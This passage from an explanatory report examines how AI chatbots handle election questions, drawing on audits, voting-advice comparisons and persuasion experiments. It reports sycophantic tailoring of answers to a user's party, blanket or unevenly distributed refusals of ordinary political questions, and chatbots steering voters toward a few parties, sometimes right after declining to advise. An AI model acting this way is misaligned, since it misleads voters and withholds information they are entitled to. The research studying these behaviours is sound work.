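High averages can also hide unequal treatment. When the evidence was missing, vague or contradictory, the models appeared to rely on what they already associated with a party. Peters and colleagues checked this by replacing party names with labels such as "Party A" and by asking for answers in English, and both changes affected the results. A voter who asks about a party with a vague manifesto may therefore get an answer based on the party's reputation rather than its policy.

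OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models for political slant. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes how OpenAI writes about 500 prompts in five versions each, every version with a different political slant, and grades the answers for bias. Anthropic published a test in November 2025 that uses pairs of prompts asking for opposing positions on the same issue. A pair might ask for the best case for stricter voter ID laws and then the best case against them. If the model writes a full essay for one side and a hedged paragraph for the other, comparing them reveals a slant that neither text would show alone.

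Both tests are limited because they vary the slant of the request but not the person making it, and they stop after one answer. Companies also have an obvious interest in scoring well, although Anthropic has made its test public so that others can run it. Forum AI's failure rate for election answers, which Bloomberg reported, can't replace these tests because it doesn't measure bias alone.

### Refusing to answer

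A chatbot can also favour a side by answering questions about one candidate and declining the same questions about another. Refusals may depend on the language of the question. In a study by Urman and Makhortykh that Timoneda cites, Google's chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian but 19 percent of those asked in English.

A chatbot that refuses everyone is even-handed, but it gives voters no answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of Barmettler's referendum questions when it was given the short German summary. It would seem perfectly neutral in a test that looked only for one-sided answers.

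Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with systems from six developers to test whether refusals depend on the user's political identity. In each, the user revealed a political identity during small talk, asked about a topic and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda assigned the identity at random and kept everything else the same. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless control, pineapple on pizza. An answer that discussed the topic without taking a position counted as a refusal.

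Gemma, a Google model, refused to take a position on abortion with any type of user. Claude took one with 35 percent of strongly conservative users but politely refused almost everyone else. Claude didn't move toward the conservative users' views. It isn't obvious which group was treated better, but an audit that ignored users' identities would have missed the difference.

### The MIT record of the 2024 election

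An MIT study by Cen and colleagues produced the first long record of chatbot answers during an election by questioning models almost daily in the 2024 US presidential campaign. The researchers asked 573 questions in 22 versions each and collected more than 16 million responses, according to Fortune (2025).

Some questions had answers that shouldn't change during a campaign, such as the election date, while others asked about recent events. If answers to the stable questions changed, the cause was more likely a change in the model than the news. To compare two answers, the team converted each into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, then calculated 1 − (u·v)/(|u||v|), where u and v are the two lists. The result is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles, which is read as the answers being unrelated in meaning.

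Answers shifted abruptly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. Only the October shift matched a known update, a new version of GPT-4o. The changes were often minor. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict the vote shares of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, explaining that nobody could do so accurately. Afterwards, it typically began with an apology. Both before and after, it wrongly questioned whether Harris was the nominee. The method detects changes in answers but not whether they moved left or right, so these shifts aren't evidence of slant.

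The same limit applies to the finding that answers change when users state their identity. Gemini models were the most sensitive to lines such as "I am a Democrat", followed by Claude and then GPT. Answers about candidates, campaign events and the importance of the election changed most.

Cen and colleagues also asked the models which candidate was the most trustworthy, corrupt, compassionate and so on. The models most often linked Trump with "divisive", "corrupt" and "temperamental", and often linked Harris with "compassionate" and "honorable". GPT models declined these questions most often and Gemini models least often. The wording pushes a model to name somebody, and voters rarely ask for the most "temperamental" candidate. The adjectives may also reflect how the press described the two candidates. Still, these answers are the study's clearest sign that the models were more favourable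 to Harris.

Chara Podimata, who co-wrote the study, leads a follow-up project on the 2026 midterms with her MIT colleagues Adam Berinsky and Charles Stewart III. Its public dashboard is the LLM Election Observatory, according to Abazorius (2026) in *Q&A*. Every few days the team asks several chatbots a fixed set of questions, varying the user's location, party and identity. In September the researchers said it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias, Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*. Berinsky still advised voters to be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

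Repeated testing can also detect short-lived changes. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) describe their own system, AI Watchman, which repeats questions on hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion than usual, then returned to its normal rate a week later. Metaxa and Engler can't show what caused the rise. A similar rise in refusals to answer questions about a candidate in the last week of a campaign could affect many voters and end before anyone investigated.

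### Sycophancy and tailoring to the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, develops during training, when people rank alternative answers to the same question. They tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and the model learns to write more of those. Timoneda cites research in which arguing over several turns produced two to three times as much sycophancy as asking a direct question.

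In one example from the Princeton audit, a Democrat asked ChatGPT whom to vote for in Michigan's Senate race and said that protecting democracy mattered most. The answer favoured neither side when ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations was switched off. With memory on, ChatGPT's answer to the same question recommended the Democratic candidate and got the most pro-Democratic score possible.

That answer is an extreme case. The Algorithms+Elections Project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races and sent election questions through the users' own accounts between 31 October and 3 November. It sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT's answers vary even between identical requests, and the repeats let the researchers subtract that variation. Two LLMs from different companies scored each answer from −3 (pro-Democratic)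 to +3 (pro-Republican) without knowing whether memory was on.

On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party, or a little under a tenth of a point on that scale. Some answers may have moved much more, since the average would be about the same if one answer in 40 moved as far as the one in Michigan and the rest didn't move at all. The sources and tone of the answers hardly differed, so the slant seems to come mostly from what ChatGPT emphasised. These results don't show whether such a shift changes any votes.

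Tailoring doesn't always make an answer less balanced. When a Republican in Ohio asked about the Senate race and named prescription drug costs as the main concern, the answer scored −1.5 without memory and 0 with it, so memory moved the answer toward both the user's party and the middle. But two neighbours who ask the same question could come away with different impressions of the same candidates without knowing that their answers differed.

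These results are preliminary. Switching memory off also doesn't make users anonymous, because the model often still has access to their name and approximate location. The audit has a major advantage over the MIT projects, which relied on simulated users. Its participants had real accounts and histories, and the researchers never told ChatGPT which party anyone supported.

Timoneda found much stronger accommodation when scripted users revealed their politics and pressed for an answer. On abortion, GPT took whichever side the user was on. Grok agreed with conservatives but gave centrist answers to liberals, and its accommodation carried over to gun control, which the user hadn't mentioned before. All the systems adapted their answers to the user on pineapple pizza, so those that didn't do so on abortion were able to adapt but had been built by their developers not to.

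On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems gave every user much the same answer. Grok accommodated climate sceptics the most. Timoneda also found that Grok 3 accommodated both liberal and conservative users on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. A voter who judged Grok's fairness by the older version would have been wrong about the newer one.

Timoneda's results for GPT probably differ from the Princeton team's results for ChatGPT because the questions were different. Timoneda's users asked for an opinion on a moral issue and insisted on one, while most of the Princeton questions asked for information about candidates and policies. Voters who argue with a chatbot about abortion may therefore see much more sycophancy than those who ask where the Senate candidates stand on it.

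Sarah Cen told Fortune that it could be better for a chatbot to begin with a fairly generic answer to a political question and add detail as the conversation continues. A voter would then have to state a preference before it affected the answer. That would make tailoring easier to notice, but the chatbot could still agree too readily with a preference once the voter stated it.

### What even treatment should mean

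Companies describe neutrality in different ways. Anthropic aims for "political even-handedness", OpenAI emphasises objectivity, and Meta wants its models to explain both sides of contentious issues, according to Metaxa and Engler. These aims can conflict when one side makes more false claims than the other.

Suppose one candidate makes two false statements in a debate and the other makes ten, and a voter asks a chatbot what each got wrong. If the chatbot gives both candidates equal space, it must leave out most of the second candidate's errors or pad the first candidate's list. If it uses the same mild tone for both, the difference looks trivial. A complete and accurate answer will be longer and more critical about the second candidate, so a judge who scores only slant will mark it as biased.

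Metaxa and Engler argue that making models neutral may make them less truthful, because misinformation is more common in right-leaning political discussion. They also cite research in which training models to be truthful made them lean left. In their view, it isn't clear that the public benefits from neutral models.

A weakness of that argument is that somebody has to choose which claims to check and decide which are false. If training for truthfulness moves a model left, the facts may favour the left on the issues in the training data, or the people who compiled the data may have chosen issues where the facts favour the left. LLMs now do much of the scoring in this field, and they also lean left on questionnaires. An auditor who uses them should check their scores against those of human judges from both parties.

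A Trump administration executive order also asks for truth and neutrality but defines them differently. It tells federal agencies to buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Brookings notes that the order lists concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias as examples of ideology. Under that definition, a model could fail for explaining research that many academics regard as ordinary social science.

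No single standard of even treatment works for every question a voter might ask. When a voter asks where candidates stand, an even answer describes each position faithfully and in similar detail. When a voter asks whether a claim is true, accuracy should come first, with the same standard of proof for both sides, even if one side looks worse as a result. When a voter asks whom to choose, the answer should depend on the voter's stated priorities, not on a guess about their party. Even then, a chatbot that recommends parties can produce skewed matches.

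Auditors can test for uneven treatment by swapping the candidates' names and keeping the facts the same. If the wording becomes kinder or the answer gets shorter, the chatbot is treating the parties unequally. If the answer is equally critical of whichever candidate made the ten false statements, its harshness comes from the evidence. Peters and colleagues' anonymous party labels come close to this test, and Anthropic's paired prompts apply a similar idea to requests for arguments. A swap can't reveal which facts the chatbot left out, so auditors also need their own record of what each candidate has said and done.

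## Can a chatbot match a voter to a party or candidate?

Chatbots can often tell which political side a voter is on, but they are much worse at choosing among the parties on that side. In a test on 6,022 German voters, Google's Gemini recommended the same party as a simple formula 68 percent of the time. In a Dutch test, four chatbots gave more than half of their recommendations to 2 of 15 parties.

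Researchers can check a chatbot's matches against those of voting advice applications (VAAs), which matched voters to parties or candidates long before chatbots existed. Unlike chatbot companies, VAA makers also publish how they calculate a match.

### How voting advice applications work

A voting advice application (VAA) asks users to agree or disagree with a fixed list of policy statements, then compares their answers with the positions of every party. The two main Dutch tools, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, ask 30 questions each (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025, *Fact check*). Germany's government-approved Wahl-O-Mat grew out of StemWijzer and has 38 statements. Smartvote, the Swiss tool, also matches users with individual candidates, who fill in the same questionnaire.

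Anyone can check the party positions these voting advice tools use. German parties answer the Wahl-O-Mat's statements themselves, and the Dutch tools rely on interpretations of party programmes.

The matching rule is public too. In the Wahl-O-Mat, a user who agrees with a statement scores two points with a party that also agrees, one with a neutral party and none with a party that disagrees. Statements the user marks as important count double. The tool divides each party's total by the highest possible score and shows the result as a percentage.

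VAAs are still not neutral. Their designers choose the statements, and a tool with six questions on farming and one on housing will give different results from a tool with six on housing and one on farming. The matching rule also affects which party comes first. But a user who dislikes the result can look up the rule, find the statement that decided the match and disagree.

### Congruence

Political scientists call the fit between a voter's policy positions and a party's *congruence*. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, calculate it like this:

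congruence with party j = −Σᵢ wᵢ × |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|

Here x is the voter's position on issue i, z is the party's position on that issue, and w is how much the issue matters to the voter. The formula multiplies the distance between the two positions on each issue by the issue's importance, adds up the results and puts a minus sign in front. A party that agrees with the voter on everything scores 0, and the score falls as disagreement grows.

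Suppose a voter and two parties each have a position from 1 to 11 on three issues. High numbers mean support for lower taxes with fewer social services, tighter limits on immigration, and putting economic growth ahead of fighting climate change.

| | Tax | Immigration | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Party A | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Party B | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Distance from voter to A | 5 | 1 | 5 |
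| Distance from voter to B | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The voter rates the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. If the ratings are 2 for tax, 5 for immigration and 2 for climate, party A scores −(10 + 5 + 10) = −25 and party B scores −(2 + 25 + 2) = −29, so A is the better match. If the voter holds the same opinions but rates the issues 4, 3 and 2, A scores −(20 + 3 + 10) = −33 and B scores −(4 + 15 + 2) = −21, so B is the better match.

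In this example, A wins only if immigration matters more to the voter than tax and climate combined. If the voter rates immigration 4 and the other two issues 2 each, the result is a tie at −24. A chatbot could therefore know every party's position exactly and still recommend the wrong party because it treated immigration as slightly more important than the voter does. The voter could not tell from its answer that this had happened.

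### Gemini and 6,022 German voters

Atkinson and Saproza used the German Longitudinal Election Study, a survey carried out after the 2025 federal election. Respondents gave their positions on the three issues in the example and said how important each one was to them. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the answers of the 6,022 respondents who said they had voted, in batches of 20, without any information about their age, class or party loyalty. They asked Gemini which party each person should support with their party vote, which goes to a national party rather than a local candidate.

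They compared each recommendation with the party the person had voted for and with the party that had the highest congruence score. They call the second comparison the expert model, because it uses the positions that country experts gave the parties in a 2024 survey.

Just over half of the respondents would have voted for a more congruent party if they had followed Gemini's advice. For just over a third, Gemini recommended the party they had voted for, and for about 12 percent it recommended a worse match. The average gain was 7.84 on the congruence scale, like moving about 1.5 points closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance.

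Comparing the results with actual votes overstates these gains, because people also vote for reasons that three questions can't cover, such as trust in a leader, a party's record in government or a fourth issue. Any method that follows the three answers will therefore appear to improve on many real votes. Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge this and treat the comparison as an initial test.

The comparison with the expert model is more informative. Gemini agreed with it for 68 percent of respondents, while a random choice among the seven parties would agree about 14 percent of the time. But the expert model always picks the party with the highest score, so Gemini could equal it but not beat it. A spreadsheet using the same answers and expert ratings would have produced matches at least as good as Gemini's.

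#### Who would gain most

After adjusting for which party people had voted for, the predicted gain was 43 percent larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32 percent larger for people with the least formal education than for those with the most.

Gemini's advice fell short of the expert model's by about the same amount at every level of interest and education. The less interested voters gained more because they had voted for parties further from their own views, which left more room for improvement. Older respondents also gained more than younger ones, although Gemini's advice to them fell slightly further short.

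#### Which parties Gemini favoured

Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29 percent of the sample, while the expert model chose it for 19 percent, a difference of about 600 people. Just under 15 percent said they had voted for the party. Some AfD voters may have hidden their choice from the survey, but that can't explain the gap between Gemini and the expert model, since neither used people's reported votes.

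Gemini recommended the far-left Die Linke to under 2 percent of the sample, compared with 5 percent in the expert model. It hardly ever recommended the BSW, which Atkinson and Saproza find hard to place on the left or the right.

When the chatbot and the expert model matched a voter with different parties, the two parties were usually on the same side of politics. The extra AfD recommendations went mainly to people whom the expert model matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. The chatbot matched most of Die Linke's expected voters with the centre-left SPD. The main exception was a sizeable group whom the expert model matched with the SPD and the chatbot matched with the CDU/CSU.

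Atkinson and Saproza suggest several possible causes. The AfD gets a lot of coverage, so Gemini's training text probably contains more about it than about Die Linke or the BSW. Gemini may rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, which would push voters with strict views towards the AfD. It may also weight the issues in its own way, and the tie in the example shows that a small change in weight could change the match. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

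When the researchers ran the whole sample through Gemini a second time, the totals for each party were almost identical. They conclude that the findings are reliable, which is true of the party totals. But Gemini named a different party for 15 percent of respondents the second time, so its advice to individual voters was less reliable.

Real conversations will probably produce worse matches than the experiment did. Few people tell a chatbot that their position on immigration is a 9 and its importance to them is a 4, so the chatbot has to guess the numbers from ordinary sentences. It may also remember earlier conversations, which was not possible in the experiment. Covering more issues could improve the match by helping Gemini distinguish Die Linke from the SPD, but it could also worsen the match because Gemini might get some of the added party positions wrong.

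### Tests in other countries

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), a press release from the Dutch data protection authority, describes a test with less favorable results for chatbots. Before the general election of 29 October 2025, the authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and compared the chatbots' advice with the results from StemWijzer and Kieskompas.

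In more than 56 percent of cases, the chatbots' top match was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV's share at 30 percent and the alliance's at 25. One chatbot picked either the PVV or the alliance in more than 80 percent of cases. The online magazine Tech Policy Press reports that there were 15 parties. With equal numbers of profiles for each, a perfect matcher would have picked one of those two about 13 percent of the time.

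Four parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA) and the farmers' party BBB, almost never came first, even when a profile matched their positions exactly. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that one party on each side had "sucked up all the votes" in its corner. He thought a well-known party is a safe choice for a system that predicts likely words, and that chatbots struggle to tell apart parties that agree on most issues.

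This is a stronger version of the German pattern. Gemini 3 Flash did better than the chatbots in the Dutch test, but that doesn't show how much chatbots have improved. Besides being newer, it had half as many parties to choose from and received the voters' views as numbers. Fame doesn't fully explain the recommendations, since the Dutch chatbots also recommended JA21, a fairly young right-wing party with less media coverage, surprisingly often.

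#### Denmark and Japan

Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues tested models from six families, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, around Denmark's 2026 general election (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026). They built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a Danish voting advice application (VAA) and asked the models to recommend a party to each one. The models drew only on their training text.

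The models recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some never recommended the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats, which are also on the right, as their first choice.

The researchers also had the models fill in the questionnaire. The models' answers placed them at or left of the centre, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party. But they did not recommend either party too often. As with the Swiss referenda, the models' questionnaire answers were a poor guide to what they did in a practical task. Moving a model's opinions to the centre might not make its recommendations fairer.

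Japan's prime minister called a snap election for 8 February 2026, with a campaign of only 13 days. Voters had eleven party manifestos to compare, published just days before the vote. During the campaign, Miyazaki and Hall ran an experiment on the recommendations of five AI models from three companies. The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party for voter profiles with left-leaning positions, according to Stanford APARC, an Asia-Pacific research centre at Stanford University.

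Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to the information AI systems can access. If they are right, limited access to sources explains both this result and Amanda Litman's complaint that American chatbots miss reporting behind paywalls. A party whose material chatbots can easily open would then get more recommendations, whatever the model's political leanings.

#### Hungary

The most lopsided results come from Hungary. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a campaign group, tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini three weeks before the parliamentary election of April 2026 and published a preliminary report, *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026). The researchers copied each party's exact positions from a draft of Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting advice application (VAA), presented them as a voter's own views and asked for advice, repeating each request ten times. The first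 results cover the governing party, Fidesz, and its main challenger, Tisza.

| Chatbot | Profile copied from | Correct party came out as the best match | Tisza mentioned at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Fidesz | 50% | 10% |
| ChatGPT | Tisza | 0% | 20% |
| Gemini | Fidesz | 100% | 50% |
| Gemini | Tisza | 10% | 70% |

Each row covers ten answers, so one answer accounts for 10 percentage points. The gap between the two parties is much too large to be due to chance. Simon reports in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* that Tisza later won the election with a two-thirds majority.

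In half of its answers to the Tisza profile, ChatGPT's closest match was the Democratic Coalition (DK), a party with little chance of winning the 5 percent of votes needed to enter parliament. All ten answers also discussed parties that weren't standing, which suggests ChatGPT was relying on information from earlier elections, before Tisza became a serious contender. An up-to-date list of parties might have prevented many of these errors, but it would not have helped in the Netherlands, where the chatbots neglected long-established parties.

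Liberties also asked the chatbots what percentage of the voter's views matched each party. The percentages changed between identical requests. For the same Fidesz profile, ChatGPT once gave the Socialists (MSZP) a match of 25 to 35 percent and another time 60 to 70 percent. A VAA returns the same percentages each time it is given the same answers. Gemini sometimes put nearly all the opposition parties at the same distance from Fidesz, despite their obvious differences.

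ChatGPT never told these users outright whom to vote for, and Gemini did so only for the Fidesz profile. Both still analysed the parties in ways that pointed users to a few of them, sometimes after refusing to give advice. Simon thinks such a refusal may make the answer that follows more credible. So although ChatGPT rarely made outright recommendations in the Princeton audit, it may still have steered those users.

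### Matching voters with American candidates

All of these tests concern parties. American voters often choose between individual candidates, and in a party primary those candidates all belong to the same party, so matching a voter to a party doesn't help. In NPR's own test, published the day before the midterms, four of five chatbots produced lists of candidates. Checking whether such a list suits a particular voter is difficult because few American races have a VAA to compare it with. A nationwide VAA would need answers from candidates for every office, down to school boards.

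One example of what voters do instead is the conversation Adam Johnson, the designer in West Virginia, had with ChatGPT. NPR reports that ChatGPT had declined to help when he raised politics before. This time it said that it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but that it could compare candidates on criteria he chose. Johnson explained that he usually votes for Republicans, but chooses a Democrat or a third party when the Republican belongs to Donald Trump's MAGA movement.

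He then asked about immigration, an issue on which he leans left. ChatGPT listed several measures that the Republican senator, Shelley Moore Capito, had supported. It had much less on the Democrat, Rachel Fetty Anderson, who had published little on the subject. It wrote that it had avoided assigning her generic Democratic positions.

That is better than guessing when information is missing. But Johnson still had to compare a senator's detailed record with almost no information about the other candidate, and voters will have the same problem with most challengers for minor offices. A VAA avoids this by asking both candidates the same questions, although it also fails if one of them doesn't reply.

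Johnson told NPR that ChatGPT is "kind of a people pleaser". He had told it his party leanings before asking about any candidate, which a sycophantic chatbot could use to tailor its answers. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on behaviour at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select points that push users further the way they already lean. They would then become more confident without learning much. Congruence scores don't have this problem because the formula doesn't include the party a voter says they like.

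Some voters have used chatbots to build tools that help other people look up their ballots. Yamil Velez, a Columbia political scientist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that election tools should ideally draw on a curated and verified database of candidates' policies. Such a database would address missing records and outdated party lists, but it would not determine how a chatbot weighs the information it finds.

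### Should chatbots give voting advice?

Atkinson and Saproza's main argument for using chatbots is that they could reach more voters. Users of voting advice applications (VAAs) tend to be young, well educated and interested in politics, so VAAs mostly help people who need little help. Chatbots are already in apps that people use for recipes and job applications. A voter who would never look for a VAA might ask a chatbot about the election, and the German results suggest that voters with little interest in politics have the most to gain.

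So far, few such voters seem to be asking, and in the Change Research poll undecided Americans were less likely than others to plan to ask. Dutch voters consulted StemWijzer, a voting advice application (VAA), 4.7 million times in 2006. That equals 40 percent of the electorate, although some people will have used it more than once. Chatbots could reach more people than VAAs in countries without a popular one, such as the United States, but in the Netherlands they have a strong competitor in StemWijzer.

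Chatbots are also easier to use. Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that someone who doesn't understand 10 of the Wahl-O-Mat's 38 statements clicks at random on those 10. A chatbot can explain unfamiliar terms. In his research, participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using the chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards, though this doesn't show that they were better informed.

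A chatbot can offer this advantage without choosing a party. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University has helped develop a chatbot that explains the statements in a Dutch VAA, using answers written by researchers, not an LLM. *In pursuit of informed voters* describes three experiments that compare VAAs with and without such a chatbot, the first with 93 students during the 2023 Dutch election. The user gets explanations from the chatbot, while the questionnaire still matches the user to parties by a published rule.

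The makers of a voting advice application decide in advance which 30 or so issues it covers, so a voter who cares most about the closure of a local hospital may not find it on the list. A chatbot lets the voter start by asking about the hospital. But the parties may have no position on it, and a chatbot that lacks evidence can infer one from a party's reputation. Wahl.Chat, which Michel Schimpf and a team of researchers launched before Germany's 2025 election, avoids this by relying on party manifestos and telling users when a manifesto doesn't cover the subject. Schimpf accepts that a determined user can still push it towards a biased answer.

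#### The case against

The Dutch authority's main objection is that nobody can inspect how a chatbot reaches its advice. A voter told to choose the PVV can't find out whether immigration was the deciding issue, or whether the chatbot ever considered the CDA. Monique Verdier, the authority's vice-president, warned that voters may be steered, without knowing it, to a party that doesn't suit them best. The authority wants companies to prevent their chatbots from giving voting advice.

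Atkinson and Saproza reply that researchers can test a chatbot against a benchmark even if they can't see how it works. Gemini's hidden workings would matter less if it agreed with a good voting advice application nearly every time, but it agrees about two times in three and its errors favour one party, so this defence doesn't work yet. The researchers conclude that the lack of transparency undermines the value of the advice.

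A chatbot could also ask voters about their views and leave the matching to a formula. It would turn the answers into positions and importance ratings, show these to the voter for correction, and pass them to a rule like the one above. The voter could then see that a rating of 5 for immigration had decided the result and change it to 4. This would help voters catch errors in the importance ratings, but they would still depend on whoever supplied the parties' positions.

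Small parties and new candidates would suffer most if many people took chatbots' advice. A party that chatbots never name loses potential supporters and may get less coverage, which leaves less text about it for training the next model. Larger training sets won't necessarily solve this, since they also contain more text about the well-known parties. Better data on each party would help more, and so would checking that the chatbot has considered every party standing in the election. Voting advice applications do this by comparing the user with all the parties on their list.

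Another objection is that people shouldn't hand this decision to a chatbot at all. Zhu thinks it is wrong to ask ChatGPT for the best party just before voting, and would have users ask about the parties instead. Others would answer that voters have always taken advice from friends, unions, churches and newspapers. But people usually know where a friend or a newspaper stands and can discount the advice accordingly, whereas a voter in Hungary had no way to know that ChatGPT seldom mentioned the main opposition party.

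Policy agreement is also only part of the choice. Simon criticises the chatbots in Hungary for giving almost no attention to tactical voting, local contests or possible coalitions. VAAs don't cover these either, since they score only agreement and leave the rest to the user. The Dutch authority notes that StemWijzer and Kieskompas don't give voting advice and only show where the parties stand. A chatbot that answers "Who should I vote for?" is advising on the whole choice. A well-argued case for DK could have led a Tisza supporter to vote for a party that was unlikely to win any seats.

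## Do chatbot answers change what voters know and how they vote?

People who use a chatbot to look up a political issue learn about as much as people who use a search engine. Whether they change their minds depends mostly on how the chatbot behaves. In experiments, chatbots that leaned to one side without being told to moved voters by roughly 2 to 4 points on 100-point scales. Chatbots told to persuade moved people by 4 to 12 points. Most of these results come from paid participants who gave their opinions right after the conversation. The one large experiment that tested covert persuasion in everyday use found a much smaller effect.

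Voters who use ChatGPT or Gemini normally get answers meant to inform them, perhaps with some political lean. The persuasion experiments are mainly relevant to what a campaign, government or chatbot company could do if it tried to persuade voters.

### Chatbots that inform

Luettgau and colleagues compared chatbots with internet search in an experiment with 1,147 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. They then researched two of the four issues, chosen at random, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated all the statements again.

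Doing research increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones, by nearly the same amount in the chatbot and search groups. The estimated effect of doing research was 0.26, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02. The uncertainty range for that difference was −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to 50% more effective. The study therefore detected no difference between the two, but it did not establish that they were equally effective. Chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, and search users took 20.

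The chatbots in this test were from 2024 and generally did not search the web, as current ones do. Search engines now show AI summaries, so repeating the experiment today would partly compare chatbots with those summaries. The subjects, climate change and vaccines, probably helped the chatbots because so much reliable text exists about them. The experiment didn't cover candidates or registration deadlines, on which audits have found many errors in chatbot answers.

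Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports a similar result from two American survey experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help, but not substantially more than people who used Google.

#### Ballot measures

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested whether the chat format itself helps. In October 2024 they enrolled 1,463 Californians and assigned each person one of three state ballot measures to study, on the minimum wage, rent control or penalties for drug and theft offences. Half read the official voter guide on screen, and the other half questioned BallotBot, a GPT-4o mini chatbot that drew its answers from the same guide. Both groups then took a quiz with their source still open.

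BallotBot users did 18 percent better on questions that required reading further into the guide, and they answered them 10 percent faster. They did no better on basic questions, which the opening of the guide answered. They were also about half as likely to be very confident in a wrong answer. When given the chance to explore other measures, they were 73 percent more likely to do so.

The advantage was gone a week later, when the two groups had the same average score on a second quiz taken without the guide or the chatbot. An AI model also judged the groups' reasons for how they planned to vote to be equally good. BallotBot helped people find answers but not remember them, which may be enough for a voter who uses it while filling out a ballot. After the election, the groups reported similar turnout. The researchers found no clear effect on whether people voted yes or no, although their estimates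 were too imprecise to rule out a modest one.

#### A non-partisan voter guide

A larger trial, with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, reported broader effects. During the 2024 campaign, researchers built a chatbot on Ballotpedia's non-partisan data and compared its users with people who used whatever source of election information they preferred. According to Stanford Impact Labs, the chatbot's users reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party, and the candidates they chose matched their policy views more closely. Both Stanford Impact Labs and *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) report that users rated the chatbot's information as trustworthy and unbiased.

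Stanford Impact Labs doesn't say how large the effects were. Their cause is also hard to identify, because the chatbot's users got well-organised data in one place while the others had to find their own. A plain web page with the same data might have worked as well. Ash and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both groups the same guide. This difference in design, and the difference between intending to vote and voting, may explain why only one trial found an effect on participation. The Stanford team's next trial will test whether VoteMate gives people the knowledge they need for their own ballots.

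*Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* reports three experiments in which an LLM answered young adults' questions using official party documents. Participants learned more about the parties' positions, but the effects on their vote preferences and opinions of the parties were weaker.

### Chatbots that lean without instructions

The best-known experiment on whether chatbots favor a candidate without being told to is *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), conducted during the 2024 US presidential campaign, when Joe Biden was still the presumptive Democratic nominee. The researchers first had 18 LLMs choose between Biden and Donald Trump 100 times each, and 16 chose Biden every time. They then had 695 registered voters discuss the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo, in conversations of five exchanges. The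 models had no instructions to persuade anyone.

Participants divided 100 points between the two candidates before and after the conversation, and Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4. The most quoted figure from this experiment describes the same change as an increase in Biden's lead among participants, from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. To calculate the lead, the researchers counted everyone who gave Biden more than 50 points as a Biden voter and everyone who gave him exactly 50 as undecided, so a person who moved from 50 to 51 added a whole vote to his total. About a quarter of the participants who started at 50 moved to his side.

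Another 240 people wrote down their thoughts about the candidates without using a chatbot, to check whether thinking about politics was enough to cause the shift. Chatbot users moved 1.5 to 2.3 points further towards Biden than this group did, depending on the model. This difference is the best estimate of the chatbots' effect and is about half the change in the lead.

The models' political lean explains only part of the result. Undecided people moved furthest after talking to Llama 3, the most pro-Biden of the three. But Llama 3 moved Trump supporters the least, and some of them complained about its left-wing views and became more attached to Trump. GPT-4, whose answers leaned least, moved Trump supporters by 3.3 points, and some of them said they changed their view because the answers seemed fair.

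Potter and colleagues had no group that used a search engine. In the British experiment on knowledge, researching the issues made people more progressive, and the effect was equal for chatbots and search. If Americans react the same way, some of the movement towards Biden may have come from reading about policy, and a search engine might have caused it too.

A later experiment linked the shift more directly to the model's own position. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025) compared 43 LLMs with American legislators, judges and voters to place each model politically, then randomly assigned voters to discuss a policy issue with one. The voters moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position. People who followed the news closely or were interested in politics moved as much as everyone else, which suggests that being informed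 may not protect voters from a slanted answer.

#### When is a change of mind a problem?

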